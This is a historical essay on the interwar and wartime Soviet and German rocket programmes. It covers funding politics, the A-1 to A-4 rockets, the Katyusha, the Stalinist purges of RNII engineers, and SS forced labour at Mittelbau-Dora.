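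The state needed something like this because its officials knew less than the designers. An official could order 1,000 guns of a known type from a factory, but not an engine that nobody had invented, so most proposals came from designers. In 1941 the minister for the aircraft industry recalled that Soviet work on jet engines had begun "on the initiative of a few engineers". If one office turned a designer down, he tried a higher one, and some designers diverted money from other work to get early results.

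Some proposals were easy to reject. In April 1932 an engineer named Blau sent the Army an aircraft engine design, and one referee complained of his "naivety" and his ignorance of the basics of jet propulsion. GIRD's proposals were much better, but Tukhachevsky could not judge from that whether a rocket plane would take one year or ten. The usual response to such uncertainty was to give many projects a little money each and ask for regular reports.

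Officials found it harder to know when to stop paying. Harrison gives an example in *The Market for Inventions*. A project is expected to take two years at 100,000 roubles a year, and success would be worth a million. If the chance of success is 25 per cent, the expected value is 250,000 roubles against a cost of 200,000, so the official approves it. Two years later there is no result, and the designers ask for another year. The official now puts the chance of success at only 20 per cent, which lowers the expected value to 200,000 roubles. But the first 200,000 is already spent, and the extra year costs only 100,000. The project therefore looks like a better bargain than it did at the start, even though he would not have approved it if he had known it would cost 300,000.

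Tsander's motor was more than a year late and the auditors had found gaps in GIRD's accounts, but the Army kept paying and then took on the whole group.

Harrison describes a second market, in which officials competed for laboratories and teams that already existed. A merger let the new owner benefit from equipment, training and practical knowledge that somebody else had paid for. It cost him no money, but he had to lobby for it and make promises to his superiors. On this view, Tukhachevsky gained what Osoaviakhim's money and the members' unpaid evening work had produced, and then lost the institute to Ordzhonikidze in the same way.

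The theory's main strength is its evidence. Harrison uses reports and letters by people who did not know which projects would succeed, whereas most Soviet memoirs were written by or about the winners. But many of his best examples of takeover bids and funding disputes come from the later 1930s and the war, and he has fewer documents from 1931 to 1934. The letters may also be biased, because designers who wanted money had good reason to exaggerate foreign progress and their rivals' faults.

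### Whether GIRD wanted the merger

Harrison compares the merger to a "friendly corporate takeover" of a private technology start-up. "Friendly" is fair, but the rest of the comparison is weaker. A start-up's owners can refuse an offer, or sell to somebody else and keep the money, whereas GIRD's members had nothing to sell. They could stay with Osoaviakhim, which had little money, or move to the Army, and both belonged to the same state.

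The story of a willing merger may also be unreliable. Much of it comes from Soviet biographies and memoirs, and Winter points out that Soviet historians do not discuss what the groups lost in independence and comradeship. The Leningrad leaders who wrote in support of the plan needed money from the man they were writing to.

But the timing suggests that GIRD's leaders wanted the merger. They were discussing it with Tukhachevsky in February 1932, six months before the Army began to fund them, so they were not giving in to pressure from a funder they already depended on. Korolev's complaint of May 1934 is even better evidence, because it survives in the Army's own archive and he wrote it when he was unhappy with the result. He asked Tukhachevsky for help against Kleimenov and did not blame the Army for taking over his group.

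GIRD's leaders seem to have expected to share control of an institute run by a sympathetic general, but the institute belonged to heavy industry and its director preferred powder rockets. Nebel had turned down the German Army's terms because he would no longer have been in charge. Tukhachevsky offered Korolev better terms, making him deputy director and bringing his colleagues along, but Korolev held the post only until January.

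Siddiqi notes that some of GIRD's amateur engineers chose not to join RNII and carried on under Osoaviakhim, where a group led by Igor Merkulov built solid-fuel rockets and ramjets until the late 1930s. The Leningrad group continued under a new name. In 1935, enthusiasts in Kandalaksha, near the Arctic Circle, launched a home-made rocket. By then, the Gestapo was warning young men like Püllenberg in Germany to stop such work.

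## What the military institutes built and what became of spaceflight

In 1935 the Soviet rocket institute, RNII, had about five times as many staff as the German Army's team at Kummersdorf, which had about 80. Many people at RNII worked on powder rockets, so the comparison overstates its advantage, but the German group was certainly not the larger one. In 1942 the Germans flew a ballistic missile that weighed more than 13 tonnes. According to Harrison, it was 15 to 20 times as powerful as the largest liquid-fuel rocket Soviet engineers had built by 1944. Much of the difference came from what the two armies wanted rockets to do. The German missile had to reach about a fifth of orbital speed, while the Red Army's most successful rocket could be small, slow and cheap.

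### From the A-1 to the A-5

The Army numbered its liquid-fuel rockets from A-1 upwards, the A standing for *Aggregat*, or assembly. They burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. Von Braun's team spent most of 1933 on the motor, trying chambers of many shapes in steel and aluminium. The engineers cooled the first chambers with water and later ones with the alcohol fuel, as Heylandt's firm had done.

The rocket also had to stay upright, which the VfR's rockets had often failed to do. An artillery shell keeps its direction by spinning, but spinning a whole rocket would throw the liquid propellants against the walls of the tanks. So the engineers spun only the nose of the A-1, a 38 kg mass that acted as a gyroscope. The gyroscope made the rocket nose-heavy, and it never flew. For the A-2 they moved the gyroscope to the middle. In December 1934 they successfully flew two A-2s, nicknamed Max and Moritz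 after comic-book characters, from the North Sea island of Borkum.

After two years of paid work, the Army had beaten the VfR's best height by less than a kilometre. An explosion on a test stand had also killed three people earlier that year. But the Borkum flights were enough to bring in more money and staff from the beginning of 1935. Zak collects these figures for the series:

| Rocket | First launch | Weight with propellants | Thrust | Greatest height |
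|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | Never flew | 150 kg | 300 kg | None |
| A-2 | December 1934 | 107 kg | 300 kg | 2.2 km |
| A-3 | December 1937 | 750 kg | 1.5 tonnes | 400 to 900 m |
| A-5 | 1938 or 1939 | 900 kg | 1.5 tonnes | 8.8 km |
| A-4 | June 1942 | 13.5 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 90 km |

Some of the figures are doubtful. One source lists the A-2's weight as 500 kg, but a motor with 300 kg of thrust could not have lifted that much.

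The A-3's gyroscopes moved rudders in the exhaust to correct its course. The team launched four from a small Baltic island, and all four failed. Dornberger later dated the first successful guided flights to 1937, but he must have been thinking of the A-5, which put the A-3's motor in a slightly wider body. The engineers had already given the number 4 to a much larger missile and needed a small rocket to test its controls, so the A-5 flew before the A-4. RussianSpaceWeb's *German research in the field of rocketry and space flight (1920-1945)* dates the A-5's first launch to the summer of 1938. Zak gives October 1939, but the 1938 date is a better fit with the Army papers that Neufeld used.

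### How Dornberger chose the size of the A-4

Dornberger's superiors did not tell him what kind of missile to build, and by his own account they never sent the group a written requirement for a weapon between 1932 and 1945. In early 1936 the engineers were suggesting rockets to help aircraft take off, and motors for rocket planes and heavy short-range shells. A big rocket was still "only a somewhat hazy dream". That January, Becker warned Dornberger that he would have to prove the rocket's military value if he wanted more money.

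Two months later at Kummersdorf, Dornberger was discussing with von Braun and Walter Riedel how large the test stands at a new site should be. That depended on the size of the biggest motor, which nobody had settled. After an hour Dornberger banged his fist on the table and told them what he wanted.

Dornberger based the rocket's specifications on the Paris Gun. It was to carry 100 times as much explosive, or about a tonne, twice as far. (Neufeld gives the range as 270 km, Dornberger as 250.) It had to land within 0.3 per cent of the range, or 750 metres at 250 km, whereas he put the error of ordinary guns at 4 to 5 per cent. It also had to travel in one piece by road through small villages, or on a single railway wagon through any tunnel in Europe. That limited it to about 2.7 metres across the fins and 12.8 metres long, though the finished missile was nearly a metre longer.

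The range determined the speed the rocket needed. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile launched at 45 degrees travels a distance equal to its speed squared divided by the acceleration of gravity. For a range of 250 km, the speed is about 1,570 m/s. Dornberger's team settled on 3,600 miles per hour, or 1,610 m/s.

The accuracy he wanted was much harder to achieve. Because range depends on the square of speed, an error of 0.1 per cent in speed changes the range by 0.2 per cent. At 250 km that is 500 metres, two-thirds of the error he had allowed. The motor therefore had to stop when the missile was within a thousandth of the right speed. Engineers can measure the speed with an accelerometer and a device that adds up its readings. Dornberger recalled that in 1936 none of them knew what an accelerometer looked like.

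The missile also needed 25 tonnes of thrust for 65 seconds, but the team's largest motor gave 1.5 tonnes. The accepted view was that a finned body could not fly stably above the speed of sound, and the A-4 would have to fly at four and a half times that speed. Dornberger admitted that they had broken a basic rule of engineering by planning too far ahead. In March 1936 the Army's commander-in-chief, Werner von Fritsch, watched three motors fire at Kummersdorf, and he approved the idea that year despite these problems. Walter Thiel joined in the autumn of 1936, and by the spring of 1939 his group had a 25-tonne motor.

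### Peenemünde

The Army could not have tested this missile at Kummersdorf, because a long-range rocket launched there would have flown over towns. Safety was the main reason for the move to Peenemünde, where the engineers could fire along the Baltic coast and follow the flight from stations on the shore. Zak has also found other explanations, including the noise of the motors and von Braun's complaint that he could not do calculations while soldiers were testing machine guns behind him. The engineers chose the site in December 1935, and building began the following August. Thiel's group stayed at Kummersdorf until the summer of 1940, because the big test stands took longer to finish than the rest.

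Dornberger counted four people in the team in 1932, about 300 when it moved to Peenemünde in May 1937 and almost 17,000 there in 1943. Some other accounts give only 60 or 77 people in 1936 and just over 90 at the move. The Army spent 300 million marks in all on building and running its part of the centre, about 1,400 times the yearly rocket budget it had approved in 1930.

Even the best of the early enthusiasts had not imagined that a rocket would cost so much. In 1941 Hermann Oberth, who knew nothing of the Army's work, asked for $10,000 to develop a single-stage rocket with a range of 200 miles (320 km), slightly more than the A-4's.

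In November 1939 Hitler cut Peenemünde's steel quota from 6,000 to 2,000 tonnes a month. Dornberger said that Hitler had dropped the centre from the priority list and that work continued only because he himself borrowed 4,000 soldiers with engineering training from the Army. But Neufeld shows that the order allowed development to continue and mainly slowed work on a factory for a missile that had not yet flown. He blames most of the A-4's delays on its technical difficulty. The first A-4 failed in June 1942, and the third flew successfully on 3 October.

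### How near the A-4 came to orbit

The A-4 weighed about 13.5 tonnes full and roughly 4 tonnes empty, including the warhead, and its exhaust speed was about 2,000 m/s. The rocket equation gives

2,000 × ln(13.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 2,430 m/s

Gravity and air resistance took about a third of this, leaving the 1,610 m/s that Dornberger had asked for.

The A-4 reached about 21 per cent of orbital speed. Each kilogram of the missile had about one twenty-third of the kinetic energy it would have needed in orbit, compared with one two-thousandth for a good Repulsor. The exhaust was hardly faster than that of the VfR's motors, whose 1931 bench figures already implied 1,960 m/s. Most of the gain came from carrying far more propellant for each kilogram of structure. Pumps forced the A-4's propellants into the motor, so its tanks did not have to withstand high pressure and could be light.

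An A-4 without its one-tonne warhead could not have reached orbit. The rocket equation gives it 2,850 m/s before losses, and a satellite needs 7,800 m/s after losses. Three stages would still have fallen short. If engineers had built a larger stage in the same proportions as the A-4, with a complete A-4 in place of the warhead, and then a third stage on the same pattern to carry both, the stack would have weighed about 2,460 tonnes (13.5 × 13.5 × 13.5) and given its one-tonne cargo 7,300 m/s before losses. The A-4 was a step towards spaceflight, but a satellite launcher still needed a faster exhaust and a lighter structure.

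### Space plans at Peenemünde

Peenemünde's engineers planned larger rockets. RussianSpaceWeb lists the A-9, a winged version of the A-4, and the A-10, a booster with 220 tonnes of thrust that would have launched it. The A-11, a third stage underneath them, would have put a manned A-9 into orbit. According to Dornberger, the design departments worked for years on missiles that could cross oceans and on rockets that could carry the parts of a space station.

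Dornberger gave this account in 1962, when space was popular, and the entry for the A-11 seems to come from von Braun's postwar memoir. Both men had reason to make the space work sound important. The wartime papers that Neufeld cites describe the planned successors to the A-4 as weapons. They included a gliding version and a rocket with 100 tonnes of thrust. In September 1939 Becker talked of firing a long-range rocket at London, which the A-4 could not reach from Germany. Hitler's steel cut suspended work on the larger missile.

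Both accounts can be right, because drafts took little work and a booster big enough to cross the Atlantic would also have been useful for reaching orbit. But Peenemünde never built a rocket for spaceflight. Dornberger stopped even the paper studies in the autumn of 1943, after the British had bombed the centre and test firings over land had shown how many faults the A-4 still had.

### The powder rockets that became the Katyusha

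RNII's most important work for the Army was continuing GDL's development of the 82 mm and 132 mm rockets. Its engineers improved the powder and adapted the rockets for fighters and bombers. In the summer of 1939, Soviet fighters fired the 82 mm rockets at Japanese aircraft at Khalkhin Gol, on the Mongolian border. RussianSpaceWeb repeats a claim that the fighters shot down two planes in the first encounter.

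Because the rockets still scattered widely, the institute, like Becker, planned to fire many at once. From 1938 its engineers developed a truck that could launch a salvo of 132 mm rockets, each with a 22 kg warhead. The Red Army adopted it in 1941 as the BM-13, and soldiers called it the Katyusha. They first used it on 14 July 1941, three weeks after the invasion, against German troops at the Orsha railway junction. According to Russian memoirs, Soviet factories delivered 12 million rockets of this family during the war.

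Harrison considers this the only kind of rocket in which the Soviet Union led the world, and the only advanced propulsion work by any country that mattered on the battlefield in that war. It contributed almost nothing to spaceflight. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile needs only about 220 m/s to travel 5 km, and the Red Army made the weapon more effective by firing more rockets rather than faster ones.

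### Korolev's winged missiles and rocket glider

After losing the post of deputy director, Korolev worked on winged missiles. RNII's engineers had calculated that over short distances a missile that could glide might weigh less than a ballistic one. This was a sensible way to save weight, but the design relied on lift instead of speed, and a spacecraft gets no lift once it leaves the atmosphere.

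Vehicle 216 was the first of Korolev's winged missiles to have ailerons that an autopilot could move. It weighed 81 kg and was supposed to fly 15 km. On 9 May 1936 it climbed to 600 metres, strayed 1.4 km from its planned path and exploded about 1.5 km away. Another launch that October also failed.

Vehicle 212 was more ambitious. RussianSpaceWeb's *Cruise missile is born in the midst of "Great terror"* describes a 210 kg missile that would carry 30 kg of explosive at least 50 km, and by one estimate 80 km. A gyroscopic autopilot controlled all three axes, and a rocket sled launched the missile along a 60-metre ramp, which Korolev's sceptical managers called Turksib after a huge Soviet railway project. The missile burned kerosene and nitric acid because RNII's management thought liquid oxygen impractical on a battlefield. The German Army, which was developing the A-4 at the same time, accepted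 liquid oxygen despite the difficulties.

Glushko's motor for the 212, the ORM-65, was very good. It could vary its thrust and run up to 50 times. Its published performance implies an exhaust speed of about 2,080 m/s, slightly better than the A-4's. But it gave only about 150 kg of thrust, and the missile carried 30 kg of propellant, a seventh of its weight, compared with about 70 per cent for the A-4. By the rocket equation, burning it all would have added about 320 m/s to the missile's speed.

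The 212 flew twice, in January and March 1939. On the first flight its parachute opened too early, at 250 metres, and on the second it lost stability. The lead engineer, Yevgeny Shetinkov, thought 15 to 20 test launches would have made it work, but the institute gave up on it.

Korolev's manned project came closest to the old aims of GIRD. RNII had left rocket planes out of its plans in 1933 and took up his proposal only in 1935, after a campaign in the Red Army and the Academy of Sciences. In early 1936 he proposed a two-seat craft that would climb to 25 km with its crew in pressure suits. As a first step, he planned to put an ORM-65 rocket engine in a glider he had already designed, which became the RP-318.

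The work stopped in the summer of 1938 after Korolev's arrest. Another group of engineers later restarted it with a different motor, and on 28 February 1940 the pilot Vladimir Fedorov made the first powered flight. That June the government authorised a rocket aircraft, which led to the BI-1 fighter of 1942. The BI-1 never got beyond the experimental stage.

### Research rockets for the stratosphere

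RNII's plans did not include spaceflight, but its engineers could still talk about the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 km up. Scientists wanted to study cosmic rays there, and air forces wanted to fly there. In 1934 Korolev told a conference in Leningrad that rockets should carry instruments to high altitudes. That December he published a short book that also discussed sending people up, though he thought Soviet technology was not ready.

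Tikhonravov built the rockets that best suited this purpose, and he kept using liquid oxygen. The most successful was the 97 kg Aviavnito, named after a Soviet society of aviation engineers. *Pravda* reported its first flight, in April 1936, and printed a photograph of the rocket, while German censors were still suppressing technical details. On a flight in August 1937 its altitude recorder showed 2,400 metres, though the launch team believed it had climbed above 3,000. This was slightly higher than the German Army's A-2 had flown, so the Soviet engineers were not far behind the Germans in small liquid-fuel rockets.

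The engineers could not get the money to build bigger rockets. Vladimir Zuyev, an RNII engineer, designed a rocket in 1933 and 1934 to reach 50 km, but it never got a motor, and its tail fins were used on the Aviavnito rocket. In 1937 Leonid Dushkin, who had come from GIRD, designed another research rocket. Engineers developed its motor and automatic controls, but further funding was refused because a rocket that only flew straight up had no tactical use. At the end of 1937, Korneev's Design Bureau No. 7, the Army's separate group for liquid-oxygen missiles, accepted a request from the Academy of Sciences for a 50 km rocket, but work on it stopped in April 1939.

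RNII allowed its engineers to write about high-altitude flight and fly small research rockets, but it funded liquid-fuel motors mainly when they might power a missile or an aircraft. It seldom funded work meant only to reach greater heights.

### Why the middle sizes were worth so little

Harrison argues that armies got good value from masses of cheap rockets, or from single rockets powerful enough to damage a city, but little from the sizes in between. This helps to explain why the two countries went different ways. An army has a fixed amount of metal, powder and labour, so if it makes each solid rocket larger or gives it a longer range, it can build fewer of them, and the effect of a salvo on the front line falls quickly.

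A cautious first version of a rocket plane is also worth little, because a small motor cannot push a piloted aircraft fast enough. Harrison concludes that designers would not have got from one useful kind of rocket to another by improving an existing type step by step. They would have had to switch to a new type outright, and most stayed with what they knew.

Vehicle 212 is a good test of this argument. Harrison measures a missile's destructive power by multiplying its payload by its range. On the more optimistic estimate, the 212 would have carried 30 kg over 80 km, or about 11 kilogram-kilometres for each kilogram of missile. The A-4 carried a tonne over 250 km, or about 19. The 212 does worse, but not hopelessly so. Its main problem was the lack of a suitable target. A 30 kg warhead might wreck a bridge or a headquarters, but a 1930s autopilot could not steer the missile accurately enough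 to hit one at 80 km, and the damage to a city would have been trivial.

Better guidance could therefore make a medium-sized missile useful, which weakens the argument as a general rule. By August 1943 the German air force was using the Hs 293, a guided missile that aircraft launched at ships. The usefulness of large missiles is also doubtful, because Harrison himself thinks the A-4 was too inaccurate and expensive to be worth firing at cities with ordinary explosives. But German officers expected a large missile to be valuable, and that was enough for the military to fund one.

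Dornberger skipped the intermediate sizes of rocket. When he chose a range of 250 km and a payload of one tonne, the largest rocket his team had flown weighed about 100 kg. That range required high speed, and therefore a large motor, light tanks, stable supersonic flight and an exact engine cut-off, all of which a satellite launcher also needs. He chose these goals to outrange a gun, not for the sake of spaceflight, and he limited the rocket's size so that it would fit through railway tunnels, which would have made little sense for a spaceship.

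The Red Army's most useful rocket was a small one, for which more speed mattered little. RNII's liquid-fuel engineers were left with winged missiles and gliders. They learned about reliable motors and automatic control from this work, but it did not require a large rocket. Harrison suggests that the government may have declined to pay for one anyway because officials distrusted unusual ideas, especially from people they suspected of wanting to go into space, or because a poor country preparing for war sensibly left expensive experiments to richer ones. Lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, since Britain and the United States were richer per head than Germany and also built nothing like the A-4. Harrison believes that without the arrests of 1937 and 1938 the Soviet Union would have been much less far behind in rocket aircraft, but would probably still not have built a long-range ballistic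 missile.

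## Purges, SS control and forced labour in the rocket programmes

On 22 May 1937 the NKVD, Stalin's secret police, arrested Marshal Tukhachevsky, who had created the Soviet rocket institute, RNII, four years earlier. It accused him of joining an anti-Soviet conspiracy. Interrogators beat him severely, and a court sentenced him to death after a short trial. He was executed on 12 June. Seven months later RNII's director and deputy director were dead, and by the end of June 1938 Glushko and Korolev were in prison.

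The German engineers came under new control more gradually. The SS, the Nazi security and police organisation under Heinrich Himmler, first gained real influence over the A-4 programme by supplying prisoners to build the missile. The programme's own leaders had wanted these prisoners, at least 10,000 of whom died. In 1943 and 1944 the SS took control of the A-4 from the Army, and its police jailed von Braun for ten days.

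### The arrests at RNII

Kleimenov lost his post as director on 30 August 1937, and the NKVD arrested him on the night of 2 November. It accused him of belonging to a secret Trotskyite organisation inside a Soviet trade delegation to Germany, and arrested his deputy, Langemak, a few days later. Siddiqi writes that Kleimenov refused to confess under torture, but that Langemak, who thought he might still save his life, confessed and named Glushko as another member. Kleimenov was shot on 10 January 1938 and Langemak the next day.

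In the institute's quarrel of 1934, Kleimenov had opposed Tukhachevsky with the support of Ordzhonikidze, the head of heavy industry. That did not help him in 1937. Ordzhonikidze had died in February, and Kleimenov was still Tukhachevsky's appointee. But his link with Tukhachevsky cannot be the whole explanation, because Soviet weapons engineers were in danger whoever their patron was. In October 1937 the NKVD also imprisoned the famous aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, and it arrested so many of his colleagues that one prisoner, on reaching a prison design bureau, thought he was looking at "the cream of Russian aircraft technology".

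Glushko's colleagues discussed him at two meetings in February 1938. At the second, all but one denounced him, and the group declared him "unreliable". The NKVD arrested him on 23 March. Korolev had missed the second meeting, and he said publicly that he could not believe Glushko had sabotaged anything, which drew suspicion onto him. On 29 May a test of Korolev's winged missile, Vehicle 212, ended in an explosion that put him in hospital with a head injury. He had barely recovered when the police arrested him on 27 June.

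Four senior engineers had signed a letter against Korolev. One of the charges was that he had destroyed the RP-318 rocket glider, which was standing undamaged in the institute's hangar. He denied everything at his first interrogation and signed a confession after a beating at his second. In September a court sentenced him to ten years in a labour camp.

A review on the site Humanities Underground quotes Siddiqi's description of the terror among rocket researchers as "less an act of outside intervention than a self-immolation". Elsewhere Siddiqi writes that old fights over propellants made matters worse, and that the police forced Korolev and Glushko to denounce each other. The engineers' quarrels gave the NKVD plenty of accusations to use, but "self-immolation" is too strong, because the arrests began with a marshal and the police got some of the most damaging statements by torture. The four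 engineers who signed the letter are harder to excuse, but they had just seen what happened to people under suspicion.

Historians put much of the blame for the arrests on Andrei Kostikov, who had joined the institute in 1934 and worked on liquid-fuel engines with Glushko. He became deputy director less than two weeks after Kleimenov's arrest, and later director. Siddiqi calls him the prime mover of the purge at the institute and says he gave the NKVD fabricated evidence against Kleimenov and Langemak. RussianSpaceWeb says only that, according to Russian historians, he might have inspired the arrests to advance his career. In July 1938 Kostikov wrote to the NKVD about Korolev's "anti-Soviet character", but Korolev was already in prison, so the letter cannot have started the arrests. Kostikov still helped the police and gained from the arrests. Veterans also resented him because official Soviet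 histories made him the "father" of the Katyusha, a weapon that other people had been developing since the 1920s.

### Korolev's demotion and his survival

Siddiqi thinks losing the deputy director's post in 1934 probably saved Korolev's life. RussianSpaceWeb is more definite, and adds that the change guaranteed the death of Langemak, who took over the post. The state did shoot the director and his deputy and imprison two engineers who ranked below them. Four cases are too few to show that rank decided who was shot, but Korolev's dealings with Tukhachevsky strengthen the argument. He had negotiated directly with the marshal over GIRD's merger and had asked him for protection in 1934. If the police had chosen whom to shoot by personal ties to Tukhachevsky, Korolev should have been among the first to die.

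Korolev's lower rank may have helped him mainly by delaying his arrest. Nikolai Yezhov lost his post as head of the NKVD five months after the arrest, and his successor, Lavrenty Beria, wanted at first to appear humane. Korolev's mother and two celebrated pilots had been asking for a review of the case, and on 13 June 1939 the high court agreed to a new trial. A deputy director arrested in November 1937 would probably not have lived long enough to benefit.

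Korolev also nearly died. He had left for the Kolyma camps in the far north-east twelve days before the court's decision, and he spent the autumn digging in a gold mine. He lost half his teeth to scurvy. In October he wrote to the chief prosecutor that Kleimenov, Langemak and Glushko had "foully slandered" him, unaware that the first two had been dead for 21 months. Officials found him in December. By Siddiqi's account, only 200 of the 600 people who had been in the camp when Korolev arrived were still alive.

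The review ended in a new eight-year sentence for Korolev, but his background in aircraft got him out of an ordinary prison. Stalin told Tupolev, still a prisoner, to list people who could be useful to the aircraft industry, and Tupolev included Korolev, a former student. From September 1940 Korolev worked under guard on a bomber. In November 1942 the NKVD moved him to a prison bureau in Kazan, headed by Glushko, that was developing rocket engines to help aircraft take off.

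### What the purge did to the projects

The RP-318 glider was clearly delayed. The institute had fired its engine 21 times in the winter of 1937–1938, and Korolev, who meant to fly the glider himself, approved field tests on 26 May 1938. Less than three weeks after his arrest, the management put the glider into storage. A competing team took it over that December and replaced Glushko's ORM-65 engine with one by Dushkin. The new engine needed about 100 test firings, so the glider did not fly under power until February 1940.

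Vehicle 212 flew twice in 1939 without its designer or the designer of its motor, and the institute then abandoned it. Glushko had overseen more than 70 types of engine since his time at GDL, and that work stopped at the institute when he left. Nobody has explained why Tikhonravov and Pobedonostsev, both from GIRD, escaped arrest.

Powder rockets did best, even though the purge had killed the director who favoured them and Langemak, one of their leading specialists. In 1938, the year Langemak was executed, the institute began work on the truck launcher that became the Katyusha. Several people knew how to make powder rockets by then, and the artillery wanted the rockets. Liquid-fuel rockets depended on a few designers and, in the Army, on Tukhachevsky's support. In 1939 the Army's artillery directorate decided that research on liquid-fuel missiles was of no use to it and closed Design Bureau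 No. 7, the small oxygen-rocket group that Tukhachevsky had set up.

### How the SS got into the A-4 programme

Von Braun had formal ties to the SS long before it had any power over his work. Neufeld, in *Wernher von Braun and the Nazis*, traces them to an SS riding group he belonged to as a student in 1933–1934, when Nazi organisations were pressing students to join something. He joined the Nazi Party in 1937 after receiving a letter asking him to. In the spring of 1940 Himmler invited him to become an SS officer. Dornberger advised him that refusing would be awkward for the missile programme, which then lacked sufficient priority, and von Braun accepted. Neufeld finds little sign that he cared for Nazi ideology, but thinks he could probably have found an excuse to decline. By 1943 he held the rank of major.

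Himmler became more interested in the A-4 when Hitler approved production, after the rocket's first successful flight in October 1942. But in the National WWII Museum interview, Neufeld says the SS became important only because of the decision to use its concentration camp prisoners. The rocket programme's leaders made that decision with Albert Speer's Armaments Ministry, after the war in the east had drained German factories of skilled men.

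Arthur Rudolph, the engineer Dornberger had found through the Pietsch affair, was now in charge of planning production. According to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Engineers*, he saw camp labour in use at an aircraft factory and recommended it for Peenemünde in a memo of 12 April 1943. The first prisoners arrived on 17 June, and the SS did not have to force the Army to take them.

In August 1943 British bombers hit Peenemünde, and Hitler ordered missile production moved underground. The planners chose an old mine near Nordhausen, in central Germany, which the state had been using to store oil and chemical weapons. By the end of the month prisoners from the Buchenwald camp were clearing the tunnels. The factory was called the Mittelwerk (Central Works), and the camp beside it was called Dora. The SS general Hans Kammler, who had supervised the building of the gas chambers at Auschwitz,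 ran the construction.

### The arrests of March 1944

In March 1944 the Gestapo, which the SS controlled, arrested von Braun, his brother Magnus, Klaus Riedel and another engineer, Helmut Gröttrup. The reason given was drunken talk at a party, where they had allegedly said that Germany would probably lose the war and that their "main task" was to build a "spaceship". There was also a suspicion that von Braun, who flew his own official aeroplane, might escape to the Allies with the missile's secrets.

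A few weeks earlier, von Braun had reportedly turned down an offer from Himmler to leave the Army's programme and work for the SS. The talk at the party may therefore have been a pretext for pressuring him, but it could also have been enough by itself, since predicting defeat was a serious crime in Germany by 1944.

Dornberger and Speer got von Braun released after ten days by testifying that the V-2 programme could not continue without him. Korolev's work had not protected him in the same way. One difference was that his military patron was dead, while von Braun's still had influence in Berlin. After a group of Army officers tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, the Army lost much of its remaining power. Himmler put Kammler in charge of the whole V-2 programme, and Dornberger and von Braun had to deal with Kammler until the end of the war.

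By the last months of the war, von Braun was wearing his SS uniform more often, which gave him some protection from Nazi fanatics. Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex* describes how he and his closest colleagues hid in the Bavarian countryside because they feared the SS would kill them to keep them out of Allied hands. They surrendered to the Americans on 2 May 1945.

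The engineers had been in real danger, but after the war von Braun talked readily about his arrest and said very little about the camps. Neufeld points out that the story of his arrest made him look like a victim of the Nazis.

### The prisoners of Mittelbau-Dora

The prisoners' first job was to extend a tunnel right through the mountain. Neufeld (2020) describes in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor* how they slept in bunks inside the tunnels while the blasting went on day and night, and used barrels cut in half as toilets. Typhoid and diarrhoea spread, and guards shot or beat to death those who could not keep up. By the end of the winter 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000 who were sick or dying to other camps, where they died too.

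The survivors moved into huts outside the tunnels in the spring of 1944, and the death rate dropped sharply. The digging was over, and starving or exhausted men could not assemble missiles well. French and Belgian resistance fighters did most of the semi-skilled work. Polish and Soviet prisoners, about half the camp, got the dirtiest and most dangerous jobs. The SS hanged prisoners accused of sabotage on the roll-call square. Meanwhile, it opened new camps nearby, where prisoners dug underground aircraft factories. The work killed several thousand more people, and the factories were never finished. Dora became the centre of this network of camps, called Mittelbau. In the last winter of the war, the food supply began to fail, and trains full of dying people arrived from Auschwitz and Gross-Rosen.

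About 60,000 people passed through the Mittelbau camps. Neufeld estimates that 20,000 to 25,000 of them died, and the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Final Tally* gives at least 20,000 as a conservative figure. The SS registered only about 12,000 deaths, and the memorial's *The Numbers of the Dead* explains why that is far too few. The memorial's book of the dead lists 11,089 names. It leaves out some 3,000 sick prisoners sent away in the spring of 1944, 2,250 more sent away in March 1945, most of the roughly 1,300 whose bodies American soldiers found at Nordhausen, and an estimated 10,000 who died on the evacuation trains and marches. Adding these groups to the listed names gives about 27,000, slightly above Neufeld's range. The evacuation figure is a rough estimate, so the total could easily be wrong by a few thousand.

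Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of these deaths to the V-2 programme and most of the others to the aircraft factories. The V-2 programme also used camp prisoners outside Mittelbau, including at Peenemünde. Nobody has tried to count the deaths at these other sites, but Neufeld thinks there could have been up to another 10,000.

The V-2 killed slightly more than 5,000 people, mainly in London and Antwerp. It killed 2,754 people in England and severely wounded 6,523, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen*, which also records that a single V-2 killed 561 people in an Antwerp cinema. The Buchenwald Memorial's *The Last V2 Rocket* counts more than 3,500 dead in Antwerp, including victims of the V-1 flying bomb, and puts the number of V-2s fired at 3,200. On these figures, the attacks killed an average of between one and two people per missile fired,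 compared with at least three prisoners who died in production.

### What von Braun and Rudolph did

The United States put none of the rocket engineers on trial. It wanted their skills, and the Army classified much of the material about the camp. Most of the evidence against them became public only in the 1980s and 1990s.

The evidence is strongest against Rudolph. He recommended camp labour before the SS ran any part of the programme, then became technical head of V-2 production at the Mittelwerk. A factory memo of 22 June 1944 required staff to report suspected saboteurs to the SS, and such reports led to hangings. The University of Alabama in Huntsville concludes that these reports implicated Rudolph and other Mittelwerk engineers in abuse and hangings. Engineers at Peenemünde also took part from a distance, by adapting the missile's design so that prisoners could assemble it. In 1984,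 after a US Justice Department investigation, Rudolph gave up his American citizenship and returned to Germany without contesting the case.

Von Braun's part is harder to judge. Neufeld writes that von Braun had no say in the early decisions about camp labour. But on 25 August 1943 he chaired a staff meeting that recommended building missiles underground with prisoners. Hitler ordered underground production so soon after the air raid that those at the meeting were probably planning how to carry out his order. Three months later, von Braun wrote a letter about using camp prisoners at the engine test sites. He also visited the Mittelwerk about a dozen times.

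The most damaging document is von Braun's letter of 15 August 1944 to Albin Sawatzki, who ran the technical side of the factory. *Wernher von Braun and Concentration Camp Labor* (Stuhlinger and Neufeld, 2003) prints it in full. Sawatzki had suggested using prisoners with technical training to build test equipment. Von Braun replied that he had "immediately acted" on the idea by going to Buchenwald with a colleague to look for suitable men and arranging their transfer with the camp's commandant. Most of the letter is about floor space, because the workshop had been given two areas, of 39 and 18.5 square metres, which he considered "absolutely inadequate". He also asked for privileges, perhaps civilian clothes, for a French physics professor among the prisoners, so that the man would be more willing to work independently.

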